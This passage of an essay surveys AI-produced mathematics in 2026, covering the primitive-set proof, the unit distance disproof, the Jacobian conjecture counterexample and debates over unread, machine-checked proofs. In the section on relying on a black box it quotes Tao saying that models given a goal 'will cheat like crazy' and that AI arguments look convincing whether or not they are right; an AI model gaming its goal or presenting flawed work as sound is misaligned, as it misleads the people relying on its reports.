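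The manuscript then received the kind of scrutiny Vakil had asked for. About ninety people, with help from AI agents, began translating it into Lean. By the end of November, McBurnett reports, they had found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so accepting that step means assuming the conclusion. Masullo may be able to correct many of the 293 statements, some of which could be simple slips, but he would still have to prove that step.

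## AI results that people could follow: unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture

In April, May and July 2026, AI models settled three problems with arguments that specialists understood within days or weeks. Alpöge, who later released the Riemann proof that nobody could follow, found one of them himself.

### Primitive sets

On 13 April Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave ChatGPT a problem whose history he didn't know. It came from a website that lists more than a thousand questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model, GPT-5.4 Pro, returned what looked like a solution after a single prompt, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The model took about 80 minutes, according to a comment on the website's page for the problem, Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*.

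The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The set {4, 6, 9} is primitive, and so is the set of all primes. Erdős gave each set a score by adding 1/(a ln a) for every number a in it. In 1966 he and two colleagues conjectured that if all the numbers in a primitive set are at least x, the score is at most 1 + o(1), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as x grows.

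The model's proof amounts to a random walk from each number to one of its divisors. From n, the walk divides by a prime p or a power of p, and each choice has probability ln p / ln n. From 12, for example, it divides by 2 with probability 0.28, by 4 with probability 0.28 and by 3 with probability 0.44. Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit a primitive set at most once. If the walk starts far enough out, in a suitable way, its chance of visiting any large number a is very close to 1/(a ln a). Over the whole set, these chances add up to the probability of visiting the set at all, which cannot be more than 1, so the score is at most 1, apart from a small error.

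Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had tried to prove the conjecture himself, told Scientific American that the model's raw output was "actually quite poor" and that it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao shortened the proof. In May, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, turned the idea into a general method in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026). They used it to prove a second conjecture from 1966 and to give a short new proof of the main theorem in Lichtman's doctoral thesis.

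Mathematicians still don't know how the model came up with these probabilities. Price shared a summary of its reasoning, but the summary doesn't include the function that defines them. Readers don't need to know this to follow the proof, because it is clear why the probabilities work once they are written down.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Mathematicians call this maximum u(n). A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

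Erdős improved on this by looking at longer distances in the grid. A point well inside a grid has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of five turns those distances into 1. Larger grids contain distances that occur even more often. For example, 32,045 is the sum of two squares in eight ways, so in a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points the distance √32,045, about 179, occurs some 25 million times, compared with about 2 million for distance 1.

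With the best choice of distance, the grid gives at least n^(1 + C/ln ln n) pairs, where C is a positive constant. The term C/ln ln n shrinks very slowly to zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that u(n) is at most n^(1+o(1)). He also proved an upper limit of order n^(3/2), using the fact that two circles of radius 1 cross at most twice. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered this limit to order n^(4/3), and nobody has improved the exponent since. For a million points, n^(4/3) is 100 million.

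On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model's proof shows that, for some fixed positive number δ, there are arrangements of n points, with n as large as one likes, in which at least n^(1+δ) pairs are a unit distance apart, but it does not give a value for δ. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, showed that δ can be 0.014, up to a constant factor in the number of pairs.

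The extra factor n^0.014 grows extremely slowly. It is about 1.2 for a million points and about 13 for 10^80 points, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. For any number of points that a person could draw, Erdős's grid gives far more pairs. With a million points it gives 25 million, whereas n^1.014 is only 1.2 million. By a rough calculation, the new formula overtakes the old one when n has about 10^21 digits. The conjecture is still false, because it concerns what happens as n grows without limit, and an exponent that stays at 1.014 eventually gives more pairs than one that falls towards 1.

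### From grids to number fields

Erdős's grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The squared distance from 0 to a + bi is a² + b², which equals (a + bi)(a − bi). Some primes, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), split into a pair of mirror-image factors. Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from 0, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, where 4² + 7² = 65. With t such primes there are 2^t ways to choose the factors, so the number of neighbours doubles with each extra prime.

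Each extra prime also makes the distance longer, which requires a larger grid, and the small primes soon run out. Tao gives a rough formula for this trade-off in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. If the primes are of size about T, each of the n points has about n^(ln 2/ln T) neighbours at the chosen distance. Erdős used more and more primes as n grew, so T grew too, and the exponent shrank towards zero.

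OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. An algebraic number field is a number system made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the fractions. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its elements. The field that contains the Gaussian integers has degree 2, because a and b specify a + bi. In a field of degree D, a prime can split into up to D factors. A few small primes therefore provide more choices as the degree increases, while T stays the same and the exponent no longer shrinks.

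One complication is that the whole numbers of a field of degree D form a grid in D dimensions, so the model kept only one complex coordinate of each number to get points in the plane. But two points at distance 1 in that coordinate could be far apart in the others, and then a grid of limited size would contain few such pairs. The model avoided this by using CM fields, the number systems that also define CM abelian varieties. If a number in a CM field has length 1 in one coordinate, it has length 1 in all of them, so a step of length 1 in the plane is also a short step in the larger grid.

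The other complication is that numbers in these fields often factorize in more than one way. Mathematicians restore unique factorization by working with ideals, which behave like numbers but do not all correspond to actual numbers. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, and dividing one ideal by another in the same class gives an actual number. If there are many more ways to choose factors than there are classes, many choices must fall in the same class, and dividing these by one another gives many numbers of length 1.

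The proof therefore required fields of ever higher degree with relatively few classes. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build infinite towers of suitable fields. Number theorists had later worked out how to make chosen primes split completely in every field of such a tower.

### The companion paper

OpenAI showed the proof to outside mathematicians before announcing it. According to Sawin, Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked its answer. Sellke and Sawhney then asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to look at it, because he knew about Golod–Shafarevich towers. Litt soon convinced himself that it was correct. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper, appeared with the announcement. Litt and Sawin are among its nine authors.

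The model had produced its proof in one attempt, and people had then improved the writing with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The outside mathematicians simplified the mathematics. The model's argument used many primes, all of which had to split without the number of classes growing too fast. Sawin noticed that a single prime was enough if high powers of its factors were allowed. Victor Wang suggested building the towers from quadratic fields instead of the cubic fields the model had used. In the example Alon and colleagues work out, the prime that splits is 101, and only 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 can contribute to the discriminant, which limits the number of classes.

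The result is a complete proof in a few pages, shorter than OpenAI's own write-up and readable by anyone who has taken a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. The authors did not try to get a good exponent, and theirs exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^(−38). Wang thought the brevity had made checking easier, and that people might have been less willing to go through the details of a longer argument.

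The companion paper also explains why people had missed the construction. The natural generalization of Erdős's grid is to pick one number field and take more and more points from it. Sawin shows that the main term in the count is then the same for every field, so there is no sign that trying other fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another author, had once looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had considered letting the degree increase, but found the idea "very scary". Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same experts would have found the counterexample in a similar amount of time if they had looked for one, but nearly everyone thought the conjecture was true.

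Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, proposed measuring how hard a proof is by the length of the shortest list of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. For the unit-distance proof, his first two hints are to look for a counterexample and to generalize Erdős's grid. A third, from Sawin, is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. More hints might be needed, but Gowers guessed that the whole list would be fairly short. If so, experts had little new to absorb, which helps explain how they rewrote the proof so quickly.

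At first, confidence in the result depended entirely on these readers. In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Buzzard recalls that he knew many of the mathematicians who vouched for the argument and trusted a few of them. He asked whether there was a Lean proof, and there wasn't. Less than a week later he heard from the company Logical Intelligence, which announced its formalization on 28 May in *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026). People had read this proof before a computer checked it, whereas with the Riemann hypothesis the computer check came first.

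Alpöge also found a one-page argument that uses only fields generated by i and square roots of primes. It gives fewer pairs than n^(1+δ), but enough to disprove a stronger version of the conjecture, in which the upper limit is n^(1 + C/ln ln n) for some fixed C. On 11 June a team of AI agents formalized it in a working day, according to *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*. Tao describes a construction of the same kind, found with Anthropic's model Mythos, as a halfway point between Erdős's grid and OpenAI's fields. He thinks people or AI could easily have discovered it first and then worked up to the full result.

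Mathematicians are still far from knowing the true exponent. By late May Eric Naslund, working partly with ChatGPT, had raised Sawin's 1.014 to about 1.0358, according to the table in *Erdős unit distance exponent*. The table marks this value as unverified, though Tao was quoting it as known in July. Sawin also showed that the method can't reach an exponent above about 1.243, so it can't close the gap to 4/3 by itself. Lowering the upper limit looks no easier. Tao points out that if the unit circle in the problem is replaced with a parabola, the number of pairs does reach order n^(4/3), so proving a better limit would require using a property of circles that parabolas lack.

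In the companion paper, Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, gave a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had improved anyone's understanding of discrete geometry. The proof showed that number theory is much more relevant to such questions than people had suspected, but brought no new geometric tools. Mathematicians soon used number fields of high degree on other problems. *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (Bloom, 2026) explains a related counterexample about sums and products of real numbers, and by July the idea had inspired *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026).

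### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns equally many, each given by a polynomial in the inputs. For example, F(x, y) = (x, y + x²) is a polynomial map. Its inverse, G(x, y) = (x, y − x²), recovers the original inputs and is also a polynomial map.

The Jacobian determinant of a map is the determinant of a square table containing the derivative of each polynomial with respect to each variable. For the map above, the table has rows (1, 0) and (2x, 1), so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 0 × 2x = 1. If the determinant is nonzero at a point, the map has an inverse in a small region around that point. Over the complex numbers, a polynomial that is never zero must be constant, so a map has a local inverse everywhere exactly when its determinant is a nonzero constant.

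In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture, that every such map has a polynomial inverse on the whole space. The one-variable case is easy, because a polynomial whose derivative is a nonzero constant has the form ax + b. In several variables, Stuart Wang proved the conjecture for polynomials of degree at most 2. Sergey Pinchuk found a reason for doubt, a polynomial map in two real variables whose determinant is never zero but which sends different points to the same place. But its determinant is not constant, since a polynomial can vary over the real numbers without ever being zero, so the map did not disprove the original conjecture.

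Alpöge posted his counterexample on X on 20 July 2026. New Scientist gave the date as 19 July, as quoted in Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87 year old mathematical conjecture*, perhaps because of the time difference. He had found it with Claude Fable 5, after Akhil Mathew prompted the question. The formula takes up 216 characters. With u = 1 + xy, it sends (x, y, z) to these three polynomials:

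> f₁ = u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
>
> f₂ = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
>
> f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who can differentiate polynomials can check that the determinant is constant, and a symmetry shortens the work. Suppose we multiply x by a nonzero number λ, divide y by λ and divide z by λ². This divides f₁ by λ² and f₂ by λ, and multiplies f₃ by λ. The inputs and the outputs are scaled by the same overall factor, 1/λ², so the determinant stays the same. If x is not zero, choosing λ = 1/x moves the point to one where x = 1, so we only need the determinant there. Differentiating first and then setting x = 1, which makes u = 1 + y, gives this table:

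| | Derivative in x | Derivative in y | Derivative in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 3yu²z + 7y³ + 6y⁴ | 3u²z + 8y + 21y² + 12y³ | u³ |
| f₂ | 3u(1 + 3y)z + 12y² + 18y³ | 1 + 24y + 27y² + 6uz | 3u² |
| f₃ | 2 − 6y − 3z | −3 | −1 |

Adding a multiple of one column to another does not change a determinant. We can therefore add 2 − 6y − 3z times the third column to the first, subtract three times the third column from the second, and finally add the new first column to the second. The columns are now (A, B, 0), (−u, −2, 0) and (u³, 3u², −1), where

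> A = 2 − 12y² − 9y³ − 3u²z
>
> B = 6 − 6y − 18y² − 6uz

The determinant of this simpler table is 2A − uB. The terms with z cancel, which leaves (4 − 24y² − 18y³) − (6 − 24y² − 18y³) = −2. This covers every point where x is not zero, and a polynomial that equals −2 at all those points must equal −2 everywhere.

To refute the conjecture, we now need two different points with the same image. At (0, 0, −1/4) the map gives (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2) we have u = −1/2 and 4 + 3xy = −1/2, so

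> f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
>
> f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
>
> f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

By the symmetry with λ = −1, the point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also has the same image. The map has no inverse because it sends three different points to the same place. Keeping these three polynomials and leaving the extra variables unchanged gives a counterexample in four or more dimensions. The two-dimensional case was still open in September, according to *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

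Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the calculation in Isabelle, a proof-checking program like Lean, and date their work to the day of the announcement. Lean versions appeared that day too. These computer checks were hardly necessary, because a careful student could do the whole check by hand in an afternoon.

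### Why the formula works

The check shows that the conjecture is false but not how the formula was found. A polynomial map of degree seven in three variables can have a Jacobian determinant of degree 18, with 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term. All of these must be zero, and the map has only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would have had little chance of success. (Tao makes a similar comparison, though his figure of 1,299 appears to be a slip.)

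The day after the announcement, Tao explained the geometry behind the formula in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. He begins by multiplying a linear polynomial L = ap + bq by a quadratic one Q = cp² + dpq + eq², where p and q are variables. The product is a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been L, so three different pairs (L, Q) have the same product.

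Tao then requires a quantity called the resultant to equal 1. The resultant is zero exactly when L and Q share a root, so this condition ensures that they don't. It also prevents us from doubling L and halving Q. If we change the cubic slightly, its roots move only slightly, and we can still tell which one belonged to L. The multiplication map therefore has an inverse near every pair, even though the cubic alone doesn't determine the pair.

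One more condition, that the coefficient of p²q in the product is 1, leaves three dimensions on each side. In Alpöge's formula, x and 1 + xy turn out to be the coefficients a and b of the linear factor. His three points all come from the cubic

> p²q − q³/4 = q(p − q/2)(p + q/2)

Choosing q as the linear factor gives (0, 0, −1/4), choosing p − q/2 gives (1, −3/2, 13/2), and choosing p + q/2 gives (−1, 3/2, 13/2).

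This also shows how the map can have local inverses everywhere without having a global one. Replace 1/4 by r², where r is a small positive number. The three points that now share an image have x = 0, x = 1/(2r) and x = −1/(2r). As r shrinks to zero, two roots of the cubic merge, while the corresponding points escape to infinity in opposite directions. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) explains that any counterexample had to let points escape to infinity like this, because otherwise a standard theorem about coverings would make the map one-to-one.

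The pairs (L, Q) that satisfy both conditions form a three-dimensional shape inside a five-dimensional space. The conjecture is about maps from ordinary three-dimensional space, so the counterexample works only if this shape is equivalent to that space. It is, though there is no obvious reason why it should be. Tao proves the equivalence by calculation. When a is not zero, one can solve the two conditions for d and e. When a is zero, the conditions become bc = 1 and b²c = 1, so b and c must both equal 1, and the two cases fit together smoothly. He calls the equivalence a miracle and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Other natural choices for the final condition don't produce it.

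Even a counterexample that fits in a social media post can leave readers with something to explain, but they can say exactly what they don't understand. In the Riemann proof, most of the argument is unexplained.

### Why people could follow these results

The kind of problem made a difference, because Alpöge needed only one map to disprove a statement about all polynomial maps. If the Riemann hypothesis had been false, a single zero in the wrong place would have disproved it, and computers could have confirmed that zero directly. Since the hypothesis is true, proving it required an argument that covered every zero.

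Gowers noticed this distinction in his own reaction to the unit distance result. He misheard the news and spent an evening believing that AI had proved Erdős's conjecture, which made him think that mathematicians might soon be finished. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several experts whom OpenAI consulted also said a proof would have been much richer mathematically.

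But disproofs are not always easier to follow than proofs. Price's result was a proof, and its main idea fits in a paragraph. The unit distance disproof involves infinitely many arrangements of points, so readers needed an argument that those arrangements exist.

All three arguments were short, and that may have mattered more. Castelvecchi reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (*Nature*, 21 May 2026) that current models could produce proofs of at most three or four pages. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind said that the company's internal models could already do better and might soon reach ten pages, but could not write a hundred. People could read that spring's AI proofs partly because the models could not yet write long ones. By November that limit had gone, so the readable proofs of April and May are weak evidence that later ones will be readable.

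The tools were also familiar to at least some readers. Checking the Jacobian counterexample takes only school calculus and determinants, and Price's proof about primitive sets uses a formula that was already well known in neighbouring parts of number theory. Few people who worked on unit distances knew about towers of number fields, so OpenAI found people who did before it published anything. The other two results had no such preparation. Price's collaborator Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, alerted specialists to the primitive-set proof, and nobody needed an expert to confirm the Jacobian counterexample.

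The unit distance result is probably the best model for AI proofs that are too long to check in an afternoon but short enough to read. It took nine mathematicians, several of them leaders in their fields, to write a few pages about a single theorem. OpenAI did not wait for people to read its 722 manuscripts before releasing them in October.

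## The view that a checked proof is knowledge, read or unread

王, drawing on coverage in *Nature*, reports that Kevin Buzzard supported OpenAI's decision to publish the manuscripts before people had checked them, because continuing to work on a theorem that somebody has already proved wastes resources. This assumes that a proof can settle a question before anyone has read it. Several mathematicians would agree, at least when a computer has checked the proof properly. On this view we know that the Riemann hypothesis is true just as we know that there are infinitely many primes, and the lack of a readable explanation is a separate problem.

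### Truth and proof

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy wrote that "317 is a prime, not because we think so", but because mathematical reality is built that way. Dividing 317 by the seven primes up to 17 confirms this in a minute, but 317 would be prime even if nobody had ever checked. Likewise, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, it was already true when Riemann proposed it in 1859.

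But nobody knew it in 1859, so truth alone is not enough for knowledge. Someone who thinks we know it now needs a definition of proof that does not require a reader. David Hilbert supplied one about a century ago. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates his definition, in which a proof is a list of formal statements ending with the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, as B follows from "A" and "A implies B". A clerk or a program could check the list without knowing what any of it was about.

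Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, thinks mathematicians only pretend to work this way. He calls their boast of absolute proof "merely a convenient lie", and knows of nobody who has submitted a paper with proofs written strictly in Hilbert's system. He is right about papers, but a Lean proof spells out every step down to the axioms, though in a different logic from Hilbert's. The Riemann proof therefore comes closer to the definition than almost anything in a journal.

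He also compares proofs with computer programs. Anyone can now train a neural network to beat a chess grandmaster or to tell cats from dogs, and nobody can explain from its numbers how it does so. People still call it a program and use it, so one might ask why they should treat proofs differently. Proofs even have an advantage, because the kernel checks every step, while the network will sometimes mistake a dog for a cat. Nesterov draws the opposite conclusion. *Reseña de «Can AI truly prove anything?»* (Alonso, 2026) reports that Nesterov wants to keep the words "mathematically proved" for results that people understand and to call the others "merely correct".

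### Trust by testimony

Mathematicians accept most theorems on the word of authors, referees and colleagues. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that people can reasonably believe something without having the evidence themselves, if they have good reason to think somebody else has it.

In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, sees no point in letting a machine prove a paper's minor lemmas but not its main theorem. Before he relies on a promising argument, though, he asks two or three other models to find mistakes in it and then reads it critically himself.

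When mathematicians accept a theorem on ordinary testimony, somebody has usually read the proof. But they have also accepted at least three famous theorems when no single person had checked the whole proof.

**The four colour theorem.** Four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any flat map. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake eleven years later. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, completed a new proof using about 1,200 hours of computer time. They supposed that some maps need five colours and showed, largely by hand, that the smallest such map must contain at least one of more than 1,800 arrangements of countries. They then used the computer to show that any map containing one of these arrangements could be replaced with a smaller map that also needs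 five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

Many mathematicians distrusted the computer's part, but the part done by hand was hard to check too. Ulrich Schmidt checked some of it for a thesis around 1981 and found a mistake, which Appel and Haken repaired. In 1993 Neil Robertson, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas nevertheless used the theorem to prove the next case of Hadwiger's conjecture, which extends the four colour theorem from maps to networks. They and Daniel Sanders also tried to verify the Appel–Haken proof, soon gave up, and in 1997 published their own, which has 633 arrangements and still needs a computer. Robertson and his colleagues had been in much the same position as Kim for several years. Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research completed a formal proof of the four colour theorem in 2005 using Coq, another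 proof checker.

The Kepler conjecture, which Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the density of oranges stacked in a pyramid. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, after doing part of the work with his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 300 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published it in 2005. Hales had already begun work on a formal proof, which he and 21 colleagues finished in 2014. They found errors in the original text, but the formal proof confirmed the theorem.

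Daniel Gorenstein declared the classification of finite simple groups complete in the early 1980s. One part of it, on what specialists call quasithin groups, depended on a long, unfinished manuscript by Geoffrey Mason. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes totalling about 1,200 pages. Throughout those two decades, mathematicians used the classification in other proofs, often by going through the list of groups one family at a time. This is how they showed, for example, that two well-chosen elements can generate any finite simple group. Most of them had read very little of the proof, and some did not know about the gap.

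In his post on Xena, Buzzard remarks that the strongest evidence that the long definitions in Axiom Math's October formal proof are right is that the code proves the theorem. If somebody had defined one of the groups wrongly, that group would probably be missing from the list. The formal statement would then be false, and nobody could prove it. This reverses the usual order, in which readers check the definitions before they trust the proof.

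All three theorems held up, and people who had used them early lost nothing. This is good evidence that mathematicians can rely on a proof that nobody has read in full. But people designed all three proofs and could explain the strategy to a colleague. Nobody can yet explain the hardest part of the Riemann proof in this way, so the precedents support accepting the proof as correct but do not show that mathematicians can manage for long without an explanation.

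### What people can do with an answer

Buzzard's point about wasted effort is most persuasive when a conjecture is false. Mathematicians tried for decades to prove the Jacobian conjecture, and published several faulty proofs, but none of these attempts could have succeeded because the conjecture is false. Anyone planning another attempt in August 2026 could check Alpöge's formula in an afternoon and abandon the plan.

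Years spent on an open problem are not always wasted, though. While working on the four colour problem in 1912, George Birkhoff introduced a polynomial that counts the ways to colour a map, and mathematicians still study such polynomials for their own sake. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes Henry Wilton's response to the October release. He calls open problems "a resource" that gives mathematicians structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress. A company that solves hundreds of them at once uses up that resource. According to 王, Alpöge also expected the release to lead some mathematicians to end projects early and thought some of these cases would be regrettable, but he still considered it a great moment for mathematics.

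Announcing an answer too early can waste time as well. Kempe's mistake made the four colour problem look solved for eleven years. Someone whose problem appears in an OpenAI manuscript without a Lean proof cannot be sure whether to stop working on it. Lean code doesn't always help. OpenAI's manuscript on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, comes with code that proves only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls even the corollary an impressive achievement, but someone working on the full conjecture would still have to judge the manuscript. Buzzard's argument therefore applies to far fewer than 722 manuscripts. He also doesn't favour speed in everything. With Avigad and colleagues, he warned that formalizing mathematics badly would at best waste resources.

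The Riemann hypothesis is the best example of an answer that people could use at once. Bach's theorem on testing for primes no longer needs its assumption, and neither do many other theorems. One of them concerns a list that Leonhard Euler made in the eighteenth century. Most whole numbers equal ab + bc + ca for three different positive whole numbers a, b and c. For instance, 11 = 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1. Euler found 65 exceptions, the largest of which is 1,848. In 1973 Peter Weinberger proved that there are at most two more, and none if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, so we now know that Euler's list is complete.

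Long before AI, mathematicians accepted another theorem without knowing why it was true. Carl Friedrich Gauss had conjectured that the number of ideal classes grows without limit in the number systems made by adding square roots of larger and larger negative numbers. Erich Hecke proved this by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and in 1934 Hans Heilbronn proved it by assuming that the hypothesis was false. Gauss was therefore right either way, but for 92 years nobody knew which proof applied. Hecke's does, and it also gives a definite minimum for how fast the number of classes must grow.

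Computer scientists had built on the Unique Games Conjecture in a similar way. One example is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an efficient method that always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. Subhash Khot and three colleagues later showed that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no efficient method can guarantee more unless P = NP. With OpenAI's proof of the conjecture, this limit depends only on the assumption that P ≠ NP. Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the conjecture for years, said that the manuscript reads as though "written by someone who's on psychedelics". But her husband Aaronson points out that she can at least feel vindicated, because she had always believed the conjecture when many colleagues doubted it.

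The last argument is that people want answers within their lifetimes. Marcus du Sautoy was grateful for an answer he would otherwise have died without. According to a well-known story, Hilbert said that if he woke after a thousand years of sleep, his first question would be whether anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. At a forum in Heidelberg in September 2025, fourteen months before the proof came, the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He said that AI was doing mathematics very well without understanding it, and asked, "Where is our place?" But he also said, "I really want to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis", and that if mathematicians had to "become priests to oracles" to get one, he would accept that (Harris, 2025, *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*).

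This argument is weaker for problems that people might soon have solved anyway. Melanie Matchett Wood, for instance, thought experts could have found the unit distance counterexample if they had looked for one. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, had been open for 167 years despite constant attention, and no one alive in 2025 could count on seeing a proof.

### Relying on a black box

Other mathematicians have hated the idea of an oracle. In 1990 Paul Halmos complained that the proof of the four colour theorem relied on one, and wrote "down with Oracles!" The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko had earlier imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, whose results are so reliable that his colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought mathematicians who accepted the computer's work on the four colour theorem were doing something similar.

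Relying on Simon, or on an AI model, is different from relying on a colleague. A colleague who understands a proof can answer questions about it and say what would happen if an assumption changed. A colleague also has a reputation to lose, while a model "risks no reputation by being wrong", as Roytburg (2026) notes in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Tao told Live Science, in *Proof by intimidation*, that AI arguments always look convincing, whether or not they are right, and that models given a goal "will cheat like crazy" to reach it. This makes the usual signs of a careful author unreliable. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, therefore reject the idea that language models are a neutral tool and that mathematicians can carry on as before.

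Defenders of this view reply that nobody has to trust the model when the proof is in Lean. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* argues that mathematicians should demand formally verifiable proofs from AI, because a proof assistant accepts only fully rigorous proofs. Anyone with a large enough computer can recheck the Riemann proof, whereas Simon's colleagues have only his record to go on. Like the model, the checker has no reputation to lose, but people can inspect it and compare it with other checkers. Colleagues who understand a proof may also be wrong about it, as Kempe's readers were.

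This reply works for the Riemann hypothesis but not for OpenAI's Hodge proof, which has no Lean version. Someone can believe that every checked proof is knowledge and still agree with Kim that he is in a strange position.

### An answer without a method

Understanding a proof also matters for solving the next problem. After Alpöge posted his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University asked people to imagine Moses coming down the mountain with a tablet that read "Cancer can be cured". Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as saying, "You want to learn something from the answer". Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one could check the result but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist whose reaction also appears in Proofs and Prompts, read OpenAI's list on the morning after the October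 release and found nearly all the major open problems in his field on it. He was not very surprised that one conjecture had turned out to be false, but he asked "how?"

Blumberg's tablet would be more useful than he suggests. Researchers who knew for certain that a cure existed would search differently, and governments would probably fund more of them. Mathematicians have also made good use of unproved statements. Srinivasa Ramanujan sent G. H. Hardy many results without proofs, and other people spent decades proving them, developing new mathematics as they did so.

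But a theorem that answers one question may not answer the next. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats the block 142857, and six digits is the longest block possible for a fraction with denominator 7. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved that infinitely many primes p behave this way, with 1/p repeating in a block of p − 1 digits, if a version of the Riemann hypothesis holds for certain larger number systems. Alpöge's theorem does not cover those systems. Extending it to them would take more than knowing that it is true, though understanding the method might make it possible.

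In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (2026), Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, writes that solving every problem in the Langlands programme would no more have "solved number theory" than the periodic table solved chemistry. His comparison also supports the people who want the answers now. Dmitri Mendeleev published his table in 1869 and used it to predict elements that chemists then found, about half a century before quantum mechanics explained the table's structure.

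## The view that a proof without understanding misses the point of mathematics

Critics of unread proofs often quote *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), an essay by William Thurston, a topologist who won the Fields Medal in 1982. Thurston starts by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. He treats theorems as one means to that understanding.

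He wrote that people new to computers may print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for the list, because they wanted understanding rather than answers. He thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four colour theorem had a similar cause. Hardly anyone doubted the theorem, but mathematicians still wanted to understand a proof of it.

Thurston also thought that people understand a single idea in many ways. They can think of a derivative as the slope of a tangent, the speed of a moving object, what a curve looks like under ever stronger microscopes, or the formal definition in a textbook. The differences between these ways of thinking start to disappear once someone translates them all into formal definitions. A Lean proof consists entirely of formal definitions and deductions, so it can be complete and still leave out most of what a mathematician would tell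 a colleague.

Thurston's best evidence comes from his own career. As a young man he worked on foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers, and he proved theorems faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believed plenty of good questions remained, and he blamed the exodus on his papers, which assumed background that few readers had, and on his own belief that people only wanted to know the answers. By the 1990s, he thought, few mathematicians understood foliations as well as people had when the subject was flourishing. This is one man's recollection, but it shows how a run of correct theorems could leave a field with less understanding than before. OpenAI's October release could have a similar effect in many fields at once.

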